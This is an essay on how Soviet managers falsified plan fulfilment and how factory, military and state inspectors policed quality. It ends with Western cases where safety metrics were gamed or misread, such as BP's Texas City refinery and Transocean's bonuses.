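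The recorded lies were large. Where the records allow a comparison, the invented output averaged 25 percent of the plan in the court cases and 22 percent in the party cases. The average loss to the state was almost 125,000 rubles in the court cases and nearly 1.7 million in the party cases, at a time when the average monthly wage was between about 570 and 1,000 rubles. However, these averages probably exaggerate the size of a typical lie. Officials may have chosen the more serious cases to investigate or summarise, and they rarely investigated a factory for reporting 99 percent of its plan as 100.

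Harrison sorts the frauds by how managers protected themselves. Some kept hidden reserves. A cotton farm in Uzbekistan grew part of its crop on undeclared land, which made its yields look higher. Others counted output from the following month. A tank factory in Chelyabinsk told Moscow on 31 August 1943 that it had completed the August plan, but it didn't complete it until 15 September. At the end of September it was 44 percent short but again reported success. The regional party secretary knew, and told the director to catch up quietly. Then the minister congratulated the factory on winning third prize in a national competition. The workers knew they had not earned it and began to grumble, which is probably how the fraud came out.

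Managers who had no hope of catching up often delivered something worse than the plan required. In the last days of 1960, city leaders in Chelyabinsk accepted 36 apartment blocks as finished, though they had no floors, plaster, water or heating. Some had no roof. Builders had completed more than half of the year's plan in December, as they had in the two years before. Repairs to the housing added in 1959 cost 11 million rubles, yet city officials had shared a million-ruble bonus for that year's construction. Officials in Kalinin province counted nearly 20 tons of inedible meat toward the plan, then hoped to sell much of it back to the farms that had supplied it.

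In the largest schemes, the buyer took part in the fraud. In November 1960, officials in the Ukrainian district of Ovruch gave farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes to be delivered the next spring, and the state buying office paid 680,000 rubles for them. The farms had no potatoes to deliver that spring, so they bought the missing crop back at the retail price, for 1.4 million rubles. The records showed that the farms had sold potatoes and the buying office had resold them at the planned profit, but no potatoes had been delivered and the farms had lost 720,000 rubles.

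Such schemes worked because the people best placed to expose them benefited from keeping quiet. A buyer notices at once when a delivery is missing, but she may need a favour from the same supplier next month, and Ovruch's buying office had its own plan to fulfil. The average party case involved five offenders, and schemes in which buyer and seller became partners averaged more than 12. Whistle-blowers faced retaliation from colleagues and bosses, and the authorities did little to protect them.

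Punishment was severe during a campaign and mild the rest of the time. In the 1946–47 trials, after Harrison controlled for the size of the fraud and the distance from Moscow, each additional defendant added about five months to the average sentence. The courts therefore seem to have punished conspiracy as such. In the party cases, four out of five ended with a transfer to another job or something lighter, and the penalties had no detectable relationship to the size of the fraud. Harrison's explanation is that competent managers were scarce and their superiors often couldn't tell whether a manager had broken the rules for personal gain or for the good of the plan. The plan might also have been impossible to meet, and admitting this was awkward.

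For a manager, this meant weighing a large, certain bonus against a small chance of serious punishment. Harrison compares this trade-off with a 2009 survey of companies by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers. Accounting fraud had occurred in 6.6 percent of companies where none of senior executives' pay depended on performance, and in 15.5 percent of those where more than half did. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but it doesn't prove that bonuses cause fraud, because companies that rely heavily on bonuses may differ in other ways.

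### The Riazan meat affair

In December 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match the United States in meat consumption per person by 1965. National meat deliveries would have to rise from 8 million tons to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party leader in Riazan province, made very ambitious promises. Khrushchev praised them in public, and other regions made similar ones.

Reported deliveries rose very fast at first. Farms slaughtered much of their livestock, including horses, and officials counted future deliveries as already made. They also counted the same meat more than once as it moved between provinces. A province could cover a shortfall by buying from its neighbours, but this stopped working when the neighbours were also trying to buy. By October 1960, Riazan's collective farms had 2.6 million rubles in the bank and owed 350 million.

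The scandal became public in January 1961. Larionov shot himself, other regional leaders lost their jobs, and in May the government introduced prison terms of up to three years for false accounting. Khrushchev's colleagues held the affair against him when they removed him from power in 1964.

Harrison argues that some responses to Khrushchev's target would have been worse than lying. If Larionov had cheated less and slaughtered more, the reports would have been more accurate, but fewer animals would have been left to breed, reducing the meat supply in later years. Even if auditors had caught every false report, the target would still have strongly rewarded deliveries this year, even when that reduced later ones.

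### The ratchet and the honest forecast

Khrushchev had set a target that was far too high, but planners usually set targets too low, because managers hid how much they could produce. Beating the plan would raise next year's target, so a manager did better by keeping some capacity in reserve, complaining that the plan was impossible and then meeting it exactly. The economist Martin Weitzman published a formal analysis of this behaviour in 1980.

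Harrison finds some support for the ratchet in the false reports. Rewards for exceeding the plan were generous, so a manager who was going to lie had reason to claim 120 percent. In the 16 party cases that give a figure, the lowest claim was 100 percent and the median was only 100.9. The ratchet would explain such modest claims, but bigger lies were also harder to hide, and 16 cases are too few to tell which mattered more.

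In 1976 Weitzman analysed a Soviet bonus scheme meant to get managers to forecast output honestly. The planners propose a target, and the manager then pledges how much she will produce. Her bonus rises by a fixed amount for each unit she pledges above the target and falls by the same amount for each unit she pledges below it. Once output is known, she gains less than that rate for each unit above her pledge and loses more than that rate for each unit below it.

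For example, suppose the target is 100 and the factory can make 110. Its bonus rises by 0.4 for each unit it adds to its pledge and by 0.2 for each unit it makes beyond the pledge, and drops by 0.6 for each unit of shortfall.

| Pledge | Gain from a higher pledge | Gain or loss when she makes 110 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| 110 | +4 | 0 | 4 |
| 120 | +8 | −6 | 2 |

She earns the most by pledging exactly what the factory can make, which is 110. Below that, raising the pledge by one unit earns her 0.4 and costs her only the 0.2 she would have earned for exceeding it. Above 110, another unit still earns her 0.4 but costs her 0.6. The same reasoning works for any rates, as long as the rate for the pledge is between the rate for exceeding it and the penalty for missing it. If she is unsure what the factory can make, she does best under these rates by choosing a pledge she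 is equally likely to miss or exceed. If the penalty were 1.0 instead of 0.6, she would choose a pledge she had only a one-in-four chance of missing.

The scheme removes the reason to hide capacity within a single year, but it doesn't remove the ratchet. If planners leave the target at 100 for five years, honest pledges earn the manager 20 in total. If they raise it to 110 after the first year, she earns 4 that year and must then run the factory at full capacity for four more years just to avoid losing money. She will pledge honestly only if she trusts the planners not to raise her target in response.

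The formula does nothing for quality either, because it depends only on quantity. Suppose the factory can make 110 pumps by rushing, or 104 if it tests each one properly. Pledging and making 110 pays 4, while pledging and making 104 pays 1.6. The manager would lose 2.4 by testing the pumps, so she has an incentive to give the planners an accurate forecast of 110 and skip the tests.

### What changed in 1965

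Soviet economists knew that gross output was a poor measure. Evsei Liberman, a Kharkov economist, argued in the party newspaper *Pravda* in 1962 that factories should be judged mainly by profitability. Trials began at two garment factories in 1964 and went fairly well. They expanded to about 400 enterprises, some of which had trouble because their suppliers still worked under the old rules. In September 1965 the party adopted a national reform under the premier, Alexei Kosygin. It cut the number of targets for each enterprise from 30 to 9, made sales and profitability the main indicators, and paid bonuses out of profits.

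Sales were a better proxy than gross output, because a factory could no longer earn a bonus by making goods nobody would buy. But a sale indicates quality only if the buyer could have bought from another supplier. Where goods were scarce, a customer who needed a pump bought whatever pump was available. The reform allowed enterprises to return inputs they didn't need, but this was of limited use to a factory that needed its inputs to keep working, even if they were poor. Profit was also an imperfect measure of quality, because officials still set prices largely based on costs. A deputy director of the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow warned in 1966 that profit would have no effect unless the state also rebuilt its price and incentive systems.

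Growth figures don't clearly show that the reform worked. According to Harrison, output per person rose by 3.5 percent a year between 1964 and 1973, slightly more slowly than in the previous 14 years. He attributes the slowdown to the end of recovery from the war, so it isn't evidence that the reform failed. After 1973 growth fell below 1 percent a year. There is even less evidence about quality. The garment trials suggest that better indicators could help a factory that sold directly to shoppers, but nobody seems to have shown that goods improved across industry.

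In the mid-1970s planners set lower growth targets, partly because they believed managers with some slack would make better products. This is close to what multitask theory recommends when nobody can measure the neglected work. But Harrison and Kim argue that the easier plans also led managers to keep for themselves more of the money they raised through illicit deals. Under demanding plans, managers had spent much of that money on getting production done.

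### Why quality was low

The Hungarian economist János Kornai blamed poor quality on central orders. A central office can demand a million pairs of shoes, but in his words "the fine distinctions of quality cannot be centrally prescribed". His broader theory of shortage explains why customers didn't correct this. The state covered factories' losses and demand exceeded supply, so buyers could not punish a factory by refusing its bad products.

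Yoram Barzel, an American economist, offered a different explanation in a manuscript discussed in the Independent Institute's *Why Is the Quality of Goods under Central Planning So Bad?* He divides a product's qualities into those a buyer can prove in court and those she can only judge for herself. A contract can guarantee a coat's weight, but not its looks or comfort. In a market, the seller's reputation guarantees the other qualities, because a company that sells ugly coats loses customers and profits. Nobody in a Soviet factory owned its future profits, so nobody had a reputation worth protecting. Barzel therefore expects government producers to supply little beyond the qualities that a contract can specify.

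Harrison and Kim's evidence conflicts with a popular explanation of the shortages, which the Independent Institute also repeats, that officials kept prices low to collect bribes from queuing customers. They found that Soviet firms constantly pushed for higher official prices, and they knew of none that had asked for a lower price. Kornai's explanation, that the state's willingness to cover losses drives the shortage, doesn't conflict with this evidence.

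Barzel's theory has difficulty explaining thick Soviet steel. He expects a state producer to get easily measured qualities right, and anybody can measure a steel sheet with a gauge or see whether an apartment block has a roof, and write either requirement into a contract. He could reply that Soviet contracts were too weak to guarantee anything, since suppliers delayed signing them and demanded extra money from buyers who had nowhere else to go. But then the problem is the buyer's weak position, as Kornai argues. Reputation also depends on buyers having a choice, because a seller with a queue of customers loses little when one leaves angry.

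A case in which only one of the causes changes would help separate the two explanations. For example, a state factory might start selling abroad, where customers can choose, while its managers still gain nothing from its good reputation. If Kornai is right, most aspects of quality should improve, but if Barzel is right, the factory should meet written specifications and still neglect comfort and appearance. Testing this would require independent ratings of each aspect of quality before and after the change, and historians don't even have an agreed overall measure. Harrison notes that estimates of Soviet income per person in the late 1980s ran from 12 to 57 percent of the American level, largely because experts made different deductions for poor quality, limited variety and empty shelves.

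Weapons factories come closer to such a test. Nobody in a factory stood to profit from its reputation, and its own inspectors answered to the director, who wanted the bonus. But the defence ministry stationed officers there, called military agents, who could refuse a weapon.

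## What inspectors achieved in Soviet factories

The military agents were a second line of inspection. Every Soviet factory already had its own inspection department (OTK), which tested finished goods or samples. Officially, the factory could deliver only what the OTK had approved. Both groups checked the same shells and aircraft against the same specifications, so comparing them gives some idea of how much it matters whom an inspector works for. *Quality, Experience, and Monopoly* (Markevich and Harrison, 2006) examines both, using formerly secret archives that cover the late 1920s to the late 1940s. In 1987 the Soviet government tried putting state inspectors in civilian factories, but largely gave this up within three years.

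### The factory's own inspectors

Directors had little to lose by overruling the OTK. In 1934 a "comrades' court", a workplace tribunal, reprimanded the managers of aircraft factory no. 24 for poor-quality work. Three days later they received bonuses for fulfilling the 1933 plan.

An OTK chief who disagreed with the director could do very little about it. One who worked at an armament factory after the war described labelling output as substandard and then having to approve it because the director told him to. He said the director and chief engineer settled 99 percent of disputes in favour of production, though he may not have meant the number literally. At another plant, the OTK chief refused to approve defective goods unless the director told him to in writing. The director gave way, but sacked him two months later. A third chief tried to cable a complaint to the ministry, but his director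 stopped it.

When OTK chiefs from the armament industry met in October 1947, they agreed unanimously that their staff should no longer answer to directors. Having them report to the minister, which was one option, probably wouldn't have helped much, because the ministry had its own plan to fulfil. When the Red Etna factory fell short of its plan in 1940, for instance, a ministry official blamed the OTK for rejecting everything to be on the safe side. He searched the warehouse himself for goods he could label serviceable, and the factory got a new OTK chief.

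Formally, the OTK followed Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on splitting up tasks. Production workers could earn large piece-rate bonuses, while OTK staff complained that they got nothing for extra effort. But weak rewards don't protect an inspector from a boss who is strongly rewarded for output and can dismiss her.

### Inspectors who worked for the buyer

The defence ministry originally wanted much more than inspectors. In 1927 it asked for a say in appointing defence factories' managers and approving their plans, but the government refused. *Voenpriemka*, Harrison and Simonov's (2000) history of military purchasing, dates the inspectors, known as military agents, to a statute of February 1930. A few weeks earlier, the Red Army's chief of armament had pointed out that the ministry had no special staff to monitor industry's work on its orders.

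The agents could enter any part of a factory at any hour and read its technical and production records. They could stop accepting substandard goods and, if necessary, halt production, though the rules forbade them to do this just to put pressure on managers. Managers could appeal to higher authority but had no right to interfere. Only the defence ministry paid the agents, and they could not accept rewards from industry.

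The number of agents and supporting staff grew from roughly two or three thousand in 1938, a figure that is partly an estimate, to 20,281 in 1940. About two thirds of the 1940 total were for the ground forces. Harrison and Simonov guess that a typical factory had a team of 30 to 50. The ministry also raised the agents' pay above that of OTK staff. At one factory in 1947, OTK staff averaged 400 rubles a month including bonuses, compared with 600 for the agents' civilian employees and up to 2,000 for the officers.

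OTK staff resented this, and complained that the agents spent 40 minutes a day making decisions and the rest of it idle. The army considered it normal for acceptance work to take up no more than half of an agent's time. It must have thought this was worth keeping officers from the front, because officials proposed at least three times during the war to merge the separate groups of agents and free officers to fight, and the ministry refused each time. Where agents were busier, the results were worse. Agents who inspected army boots each had to cover four to six factories or more, and auditors found in 1937 that at some of these factories up to half of the footwear the agents had accepted was substandard. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the army also seems to have cared less about boots than about guns.

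The agents' main power was their right to reject goods. Rejecting a gun put the factory's deliveries at risk, along with its plan and everybody's bonus, so the agents made quality count toward the number managers were already trying to raise. They hardly ever used the courts. Markevich and Harrison found one case in which an agent had managers prosecuted for supplying substandard goods, but the party's control commission dropped the criminal charges and had the managers dismissed from their jobs instead.

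Agents refused output quite freely. In January and February 1934 the Tula gun factory made 3,000 carbines and 106 machine guns, but the army accepted only 800 rifles and none of the machine guns. The factory had presented the carbines for acceptance 23,000 times, or nearly eight times each on average. At two armament factories in 1946–47, agents rejected more than 40 percent of output.

The most direct comparison between the OTK, the factory's own inspectors, and the military agent comes from munitions factory no. 184. The factory produced 6.6 million shell cases in the first nine months of 1940. The OTK scrapped 2.74 percent of them, and the military agent then scrapped a further 10.5 percent. If all these rejections were justified, the OTK had caught only about a fifth of the bad shell cases.

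Managers would have said that agents rejected good items to protect themselves. In 1946 the director of factory no. 188 complained to the government that he was having to destroy serviceable goods. A commission that included both the armament ministry and the army reviewed the case at length and found that everything the agents had scrapped was substandard. The finding is more credible because industry was represented on the commission, though one case doesn't settle the matter for every factory.

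The shell cases are also hard to reconcile with Barzel's view that state producers get measurable qualities right. A shell case has to match written specifications, and the OTK could presumably measure one as well as the agent could, yet it passed most of the bad ones. The agents, who could refuse the cases, caught them, which fits Kornai's emphasis on the weak position of buyers. But the agents were also better paid and worked for the most powerful customer in the country, so the power to refuse may not fully explain the difference.

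### Why agents were firm on quality but not on deadlines

The same agents who sent back thousands of carbines helped factories lie about when they had finished their orders. False reporting was common in the defence industry too. An agent on the site would almost certainly have noticed it, but agents had reported only two of the cases that the party's control commission uncovered there. In 1944 an agent and the director of an armament factory signed a cable reporting that the factory had fulfilled 101.5 percent of its April programme, though both knew that this included some of May's output. Senior officials on both sides had approved the arrangement, and the defence official noted that he had done the same in other cases.

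This makes sense given how each kind of failure harmed the army. False reporting moved output from one month to another but didn't add up over time, so the army still got its guns, usually a few weeks late. A gun that jams, however, may kill the soldier using it. The agents' first duty was to ensure quality, and managers would often provide it in return for leniency about dates. On the last day of April, such leniency was valuable to a manager with a bonus at stake and did the army fairly little harm.

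The agent also had to keep working with the factory, and its managers could make life difficult for him. In April 1938, during Stalin's terror, a workshop chief at aircraft factory no. 153 wrote to the head of the secret police accusing an agent called Mikhailov of sabotage, because he was scrapping parts that the workshop chief considered serviceable. An inquiry by the defence industry ministry confirmed the charges and added that Mikhailov had links with arrested "enemies of the people". The archives don't show what happened to Mikhailov.

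Bribery is harder to assess. The defence ministry banned payments from factories to agents three times between 1934 and 1939, which suggests some factories were paying them. Markevich and Harrison found only one definite case, in 1936, when the director of factory no. 70 offered an agent cash to accept substandard bombs for the war in Spain. The agent reported him. Either agents were fairly honest or the evidence of their dishonesty is in files that remain secret. Directors could also offer favours that weren't obviously bribes, because agents relied on the factories for housing and consumer goods.

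### Why the army accepted defective tanks

Even on quality, the agents' firmness had limits, most clearly in the war years, when tank factory no. 183 recorded the condition of the tanks its agent accepted.

| | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted tanks free of defects (percent) | 7 | 14 | 29.4 | 49 |
| Average defects per accepted tank | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Tanks that the agent tested again (percent) | 36 | 13.8 | 4.8 | 4.5 |

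The quality of the tanks seems to have improved a lot, but we can't tell how much the agent contributed. The factory's managers had assembled it from plants evacuated from five cities, and its workers would probably have made fewer mistakes with practice anyway. The agent also recorded the defects himself, so a similar trend would have appeared if he had become more lenient.

In 1942, 93 percent of the tanks that one inspector accepted had at least one known defect. Other factories did no better. Of the T-34 tanks that factory no. 174 presented in August 1943, only 4.5 percent had no defects, and more than half had at least three. Yet across the whole industry in July 1943, the army accepted 99 percent of the tanks supplied. Inspectors sent the worst ones back for repairs (about a tenth at factory no. 174, and more than a fifth at the Kirov factory in Chelyabinsk) and then accepted nearly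 all of them. By this stage a rejection had become a request for repairs, which was still useful but threatened the factory much less than a refusal to buy.

Soldiers then had to deal with whatever defects remained. In the summer of 1942, front-line units reported that one in ten new vehicles from factory no. 183 needed repair, and the agent there thought they were reporting only a quarter of the defects. Over the whole war, the army attributed 12 percent of its tank losses to technical faults.

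The agents gave in because they risked more by being too strict than by being too lenient. If an agent refused a tank with a faulty gearbox, the troops might have no tank at all, and he shared responsibility for making sure they had enough. In 1940 the party's control commission criticised an agent at an aircraft factory for being too cautious, and in 1943 it wanted agents to rule on most departures from the specifications instead of holding up deliveries to the front. But the army almost never punished an agent for accepting bad equipment, even when aircraft crashed as a result.

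The army was similarly split. Officers who commanded troops cared most about whether weapons worked, but the supply officers who supervised the agents also had quantities to deliver. At aircraft factory no. 39 in 1939, auditors found that the agent had accepted bombers whose engines got too cold in level flight, as well as unfinished aircraft that came with a written promise from the factory. The head of air force purchasing had called the people who complained "cry-babies" and threatened to dismiss them.

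Markevich and Harrison warn that their evidence makes Soviet weapons look very bad because they selected it to show how the army bought weapons, not how the weapons performed in battle. By the end of the war, Soviet weapons had a well-deserved reputation for being rugged and powerful. The figures from individual factories are also examples rather than a representative sample. They show how inspection worked and where it failed, but not how good the average Soviet tank was.

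### A model of rejection

In an appendix, Markevich and Harrison set out a small model of why the army kept rejecting goods and industry kept supplying goods that it would reject. Let q be the average quality of what industry offers in a given period. The army expects last period's quality plus an improvement, γ. It then rejects a share r of the output, equal to β times the gap between the quality it expected and the quality it got:

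r = β(last period's q + γ − q)

Left alone, industry would produce at some minimum quality, which we can call the floor. Rejections push it above the floor, in proportion α to the share that the army rejected in the previous period:

q = floor + α × last period's r

When quality settles, last period's q equals this period's q, so the two cancel in the first equation. That leaves r = βγ, and substituting this into the second equation gives q = floor + αβγ.

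With α = 0.8, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.4, the army rejects 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, or 20 percent, of output in the long run, and quality is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 above the floor. If quality starts at the floor, the army immediately rejects 20 percent, and quality rises to 0.16 above the floor in the next period. The army is then less disappointed and rejects only 12 percent, so quality slips back to about 0.10. But the army is now used to better quality, so it rejects 23 percent and quality rises to 0.19. The swings gradually get smaller as rejections and quality approach their long-run levels.

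The army always expects more than industry delivers, and the gap stays at 0.4 once quality has settled. Markevich and Harrison think a steady level of rejection suits both sides because it lets the army show that it is serious about its standards and lets industry show that those standards are hard to meet, which keeps the army's expectations down.

The model works only within certain limits:

- α and γ must be positive, since otherwise industry doesn't respond to rejections or the army doesn't ask for any improvement.
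- β must be between 0 and 1. A buyer with no other supplier lets some poor goods through to keep the seller's goodwill.
- βγ must be less than 1, because the army can't reject more than industry offers.
- αβ must be less than ½. Above that, each side overreacts to the other and the swings grow instead of shrinking.

Since αβ is less than ½, the long-run gain in quality, αβγ, is less than half of γ. In the example, β must stay below 0.625, because at that value αβ would be 0.5. The army can still get better quality by demanding more. If it doubles γ to 0.8, quality settles at 0.32 above the floor instead of 0.16, but the army then has to reject 40 of every 100 tanks the factories build.

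If an army at war could buy tanks from another supplier, it could refuse the bad ones and still have enough. With only one source, each refusal leaves it short, and the factory's managers know this. The army's agent can insist on some improvement, but he can't credibly threaten to buy nothing, so his threats become weaker the more urgently the army needs the goods.

The army would get more quality without more rejections if it could raise α, the amount by which industry improves in response to a given level of rejection. This depends on how much rejection hurts the factory. Rejection threatened the factory's plan, but it hurt less than it should have because it didn't necessarily cost the factory money. Harrison and Simonov describe how the defence ministry often signed contracts at provisional prices and later agreed a final price that covered whatever the factory had spent, including on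 defective output. The finance minister complained about this in 1937, adding that factories also sold their rejects to other customers, and sometimes to the army itself for training. Goods were so scarce that a reject could fetch more than the official price of a sound item.

The agents could do little about high prices because factories withheld their cost records, claiming they were secret. In 1935 the defence ministry paid 123,900 rubles a ton for a chemical that cost no more than 70,000 to make.

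The model also assumes that the army observes true quality and that industry can respond to rejections only by improving. In practice, a factory could also hide its faults better or put pressure on the inspector, and rejections would then fall while quality stayed the same. This possibility matters a great deal for interpreting the results of the third kind of inspection.

### State inspectors in civilian factories

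In January 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev put independent inspectors into about 1,500 civilian enterprises under a programme called state acceptance (*gospriemka*). These enterprises made up only 3 percent of industrial facilities, but they included many of the largest and produced a fifth of industrial output and 60 percent of civilian machinery. The inspectors did not answer to the factory director, and workers and managers could lose their bonuses when an inspector rejected their products. *The Soviet Quality Control Campaign* (1987), a declassified CIA study, covers the programme's first six months and relies mostly on the Soviet press.

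The first effect was a large drop in production. Industrial output in January and February was lower than a year earlier, and it grew by only 0.6 percent for the first quarter. Bad weather and transport problems were partly responsible, but inspectors had also sent back large amounts of work. Growth recovered to 2.4 percent in the second quarter, but output of many of the products that inspectors covered did not recover. In the first half of the year, production of tractors fell by 5.5 percent, television sets by 10 percent and grain combines by 16 percent. Planners had allowed for a fall in combines but had called for more tractors and television sets.

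Soviet officials reported that rejections fell by 20 percent between the first quarter and the second, and presented this as a success. But rejections can fall either because factories make fewer faulty products or because inspectors stop a smaller share of them. A construction company's count of accidents has the same weakness.

Evidence supported both explanations. Some factories that had lacked even simple measuring instruments now made or borrowed them. An instrument factory in Kazakhstan brought in computer-controlled machine tools sooner than planned. Inspectors told Soviet publications cited by the CIA that workers were consulting technical documents that nobody had opened for years. A machine-tool plant near Moscow began to vary bonuses according to whether a product passed on the first, second or third attempt. At some plants inspectors also helped trace the causes of faults, work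 for which they would get no credit under a simple count of rejections. But the CIA noted that the gains were often in how products looked.

The evidence of evasion is more colourful:

- One enterprise delayed its quality checks until after dark, when defects were harder to see.
- A Ukrainian machine-tool factory hid the specifications so that inspectors had nothing to check its products against.
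- A director took acceptance stamps that inspectors had already issued and attached them to goods that they had rejected.
- At four or more factories, managers called workers back after the inspectors had gone home, then delivered what they made straight to customers.
- In Latvia, bicycles and mopeds that had failed inspection went back to the workshop, supposedly for repair, and from there directly to the shops.

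Other factories tried to influence the inspectors instead. One sent the same faulty industrial scales back to an inspector four times in a day, until he passed them. Some inspectors lost their jobs for "poor moral standards", which the CIA took as a sign that they had accepted bribes. Others eased their standards, especially in March, when factories were trying to meet their quarterly targets. Factories could also lower the standard legally. A television factory in Vitebsk got its inspectors to agree to a formal limit on the number and types of defects they would report, and an instrument plant near Moscow obtained more than 40 "temporary" changes to its technical documents in about five months.

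The CIA didn't estimate how much of the 20 percent came from each cause. Its evidence wouldn't have allowed it to, because newspapers print striking stories, and the same stories could come from a few bad factories or from a very common practice. The CIA concluded that Moscow and the factories had reached an unofficial compromise on quality, but it couldn't tell whether Moscow had quietly relaxed its demands or the factories had forced it to.

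State acceptance had weaknesses that military inspection did not. Its inspectors worked for the State Committee for Standards, which wasn't going to use the tractors. A military agent could at least expect to hear from the troops if a tank broke down, even if nobody punished him for it. The government that employed the state inspectors also still wanted the five-year plan fulfilled, so an inspector who stopped a factory's output was working against one of his employer's own goals. Gorbachev told party leaders in June 1987 that nobody was releasing the country from the plan.

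The penalties also often fell on people who had not caused the faults. A party journal estimated that workers caused only 20 percent of quality problems and that the other 80 percent came from how managers organised production and quality control. But workers lost their bonuses when inspectors rejected products. One brigade leader wrote that his workers' earnings had fallen by an average of 30 percent, and there were at least five work stoppages. Many factories depended on parts from suppliers outside the programme, so their workers could lose pay for faults in those parts. Some state inspectors responded by checking and rejecting incoming parts, as military agents already did at defence plants.

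### How state acceptance ended

The government planned to add 727 enterprises to the state acceptance programme in January 1988, nearly half of them suppliers to factories already in it. By the autumn of 1989 it had changed its mind. Two Soviet newspaper articles from that November report that, after the Council of Ministers published Decree No. 901, a national conference on quality called for inspectors to leave every enterprise that had achieved stable quality. State acceptance would remain only as a temporary punishment for factories that persistently made bad products. The American government's Foreign Broadcast Information Service translated both articles in *Soviet Union Economic Affairs* (1990).

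One of the articles, by the journalist Chernova, argues that state acceptance had failed because inspectors could enforce only the letter of a standard. At a Moscow firm that had received one complaint in 20 years, inspectors refused to pass school notebooks because they weren't sure whether the last line should be 5 or 6 millimetres from the bottom of the page. But in Voroshilovgrad, the chief inspector warned that a new production line for small sausages was badly designed. The developers apparently put pressure on the standards committee, which took him off the job. The factory built 25 of the lines, which did not fit into the meat plants waiting for them.

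Chernova also reports that when workshop chiefs at a power machinery plant in Aleksandriya demanded an end to state acceptance, the director offered to let them certify their own products with personal stamps. They all declined, explaining that once an inspector passed a product, they were no longer responsible for its defects. This is a little like crowding out, except that inspection rather than payment weakened people's own concern for quality.

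Chernova, who was arguing for abolition, says that quality had not risen in three years but gives no figures. Most of the people at the conference, many of them inspectors, wanted to keep the programme. They argued mainly that without competition, only the programme would stop bad products from reaching customers. Another article in the same collection supports them on the lack of competition, reporting that 87 percent of 5,885 types of machinery had only one producer. A customer who rejected a bad machine of a type with only one producer had no other supplier, like the army with its tanks.

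The new head of the standards committee, Valeriy Sychev, wanted to replace state acceptance with centres that would test and certify products. There were only about a dozen, and one of them had issued one or two certificates in several years. Sychev admitted he was worried about bribery, and planned large fines for undeserved certificates. He also told Chernova about a factory that wanted to sell coal-mining machines to Italian buyers, who would pay only half price without a certificate. Its director went to a West German testing centre, paid it a quarter of the machines' value, and sold them at full price. It is unclear from this account whether the machines got any better, but the director chose to pay for an outside inspection because his customers could buy from somebody else.

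## Safety targets in industry and public services

Safety measures at Western oil companies and carmakers failed in much the same ways as Soviet output targets, even though these companies faced competitors, shareholders and a free press. English hospitals and ambulance services gamed their waiting-time targets too, but those targets also seem to have saved lives.

### Fewer injuries and a refinery explosion

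On 23 March 2005 an explosion at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The refinery paid workers bonuses for low rates of injury and illness, according to *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. BP had significantly reduced injuries at its American refineries in the years before the explosion.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, concluded that improving injury rates had given BP false confidence. The panel distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety means keeping dangerous materials and energy under control, for instance by inspecting pipes for corrosion and making sure that alarms work. BP had mainly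 used injury rates to judge both. But a refinery can halve its falls by fixing handrails while its pipes get thinner, so an accurate injury count can improve while process safety gets worse.

BP also had some figures relevant to process safety, but it apparently didn't understand or accept what they implied about the risk of a major accident. Auditors kept finding the same faults, including overdue equipment inspections. As reports moved up the company, staff combined the results from different refineries, so senior managers didn't see separate figures for each one. The panel also thought BP's system probably led to under-reporting of incidents and near misses.

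The panel studied all five of BP's American refineries and was instructed not to investigate what caused the accident. Its findings therefore help explain how BP could overlook the danger, but they don't establish that the injury bonuses contributed to the explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which did investigate the causes, blamed failings at every level of the company and told BP's executives to use new indicators of safety.

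### Transocean's best year for safety

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers, nine of whom worked for the drilling contractor Transocean. The company later told shareholders that, by its two safety statistics, 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history".

Transocean (2011) explained the statistics in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. Safety determined a quarter of an executive's annual bonus, while cash flow determined half. The safety part depended equally on two rates:

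- The *injury rate* was the number of injuries and illnesses needing more than minor first aid, per 200,000 hours worked.
- The *severity rate* gave each incident points for the harm it could have done, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death, and also divided the total by hours worked. The manager responsible for the rig assigned the points, and the company reviewed them.

Deaths counted toward both rates but barely changed them. Transocean's staff worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so an injury rate of 0.74 means about 150 cases, and a death counted the same as any other case. The severity rate was 35.4, better than the target of 38. If each of the nine deaths received 30 points, they added about 1.3 to the rate. By the same arithmetic, Transocean could have had roughly 17 more deaths and still met its severity target. The formula awarded executives 115 percent of the target payment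 for safety.

The directors' pay committee could override the formula, and did so three years in a row.

| Year | Deaths | Injury rate | Severity rate | Total bonus after the override (percent of target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 2 | 0.86 | 43.5 | 87.4 |
| 2009 | 4 | 0.77 | 41.5 | 0 |
| 2010 | 9 | 0.74 | 35.4 | 44.8 |

The severity rate for 2008 is the one Transocean recalculated after changing its method. It had originally reported a rate of 34.0, which would have made 2008 a better year than 2010.

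Both rates improved every year while deaths rose. The deaths are too few to establish a trend, but they illustrate how poorly a fleet-wide average of mostly minor incidents reflects a disaster on one rig. The committee used its judgement to correct the formula, but only partly. For 2010 it paid nothing for the injury rate but left the severity-rate payment in place, so executives still received 67.4 percent of their target safety payment. Their total bonus was larger than in 2009, when fewer than half as many workers had died. SkyTruth's *Transocean Donates Bonuses to Victim's Families* (2011) reports that the executives then donated their safety bonuses to the victims' families, adding $250,000 to a memorial fund.

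### Taking the measure for the goal

Accounting researchers use the term *surrogation* for the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for. Managers can do this without intending to cheat. Unlike a manager who knowingly hides injuries, a refinery manager who surrogates may have an accurate accident count and sincerely believe that it shows how safe the refinery is, so an investigator looking for dishonesty would find none.

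In *Lost in Translation* (2012), Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler tested how pay affects surrogation, the tendency to treat a measure of a strategy as the strategy itself. Participants acting as managers carrying out a company's strategy were more likely to do this if their pay depended on a single measure than if it depended on several. Several measures may help because one can improve while another worsens, which makes it easier for managers to see that none of them is the goal. In a 2013 paper, the same researchers found less surrogation among people who had helped choose the strategy.

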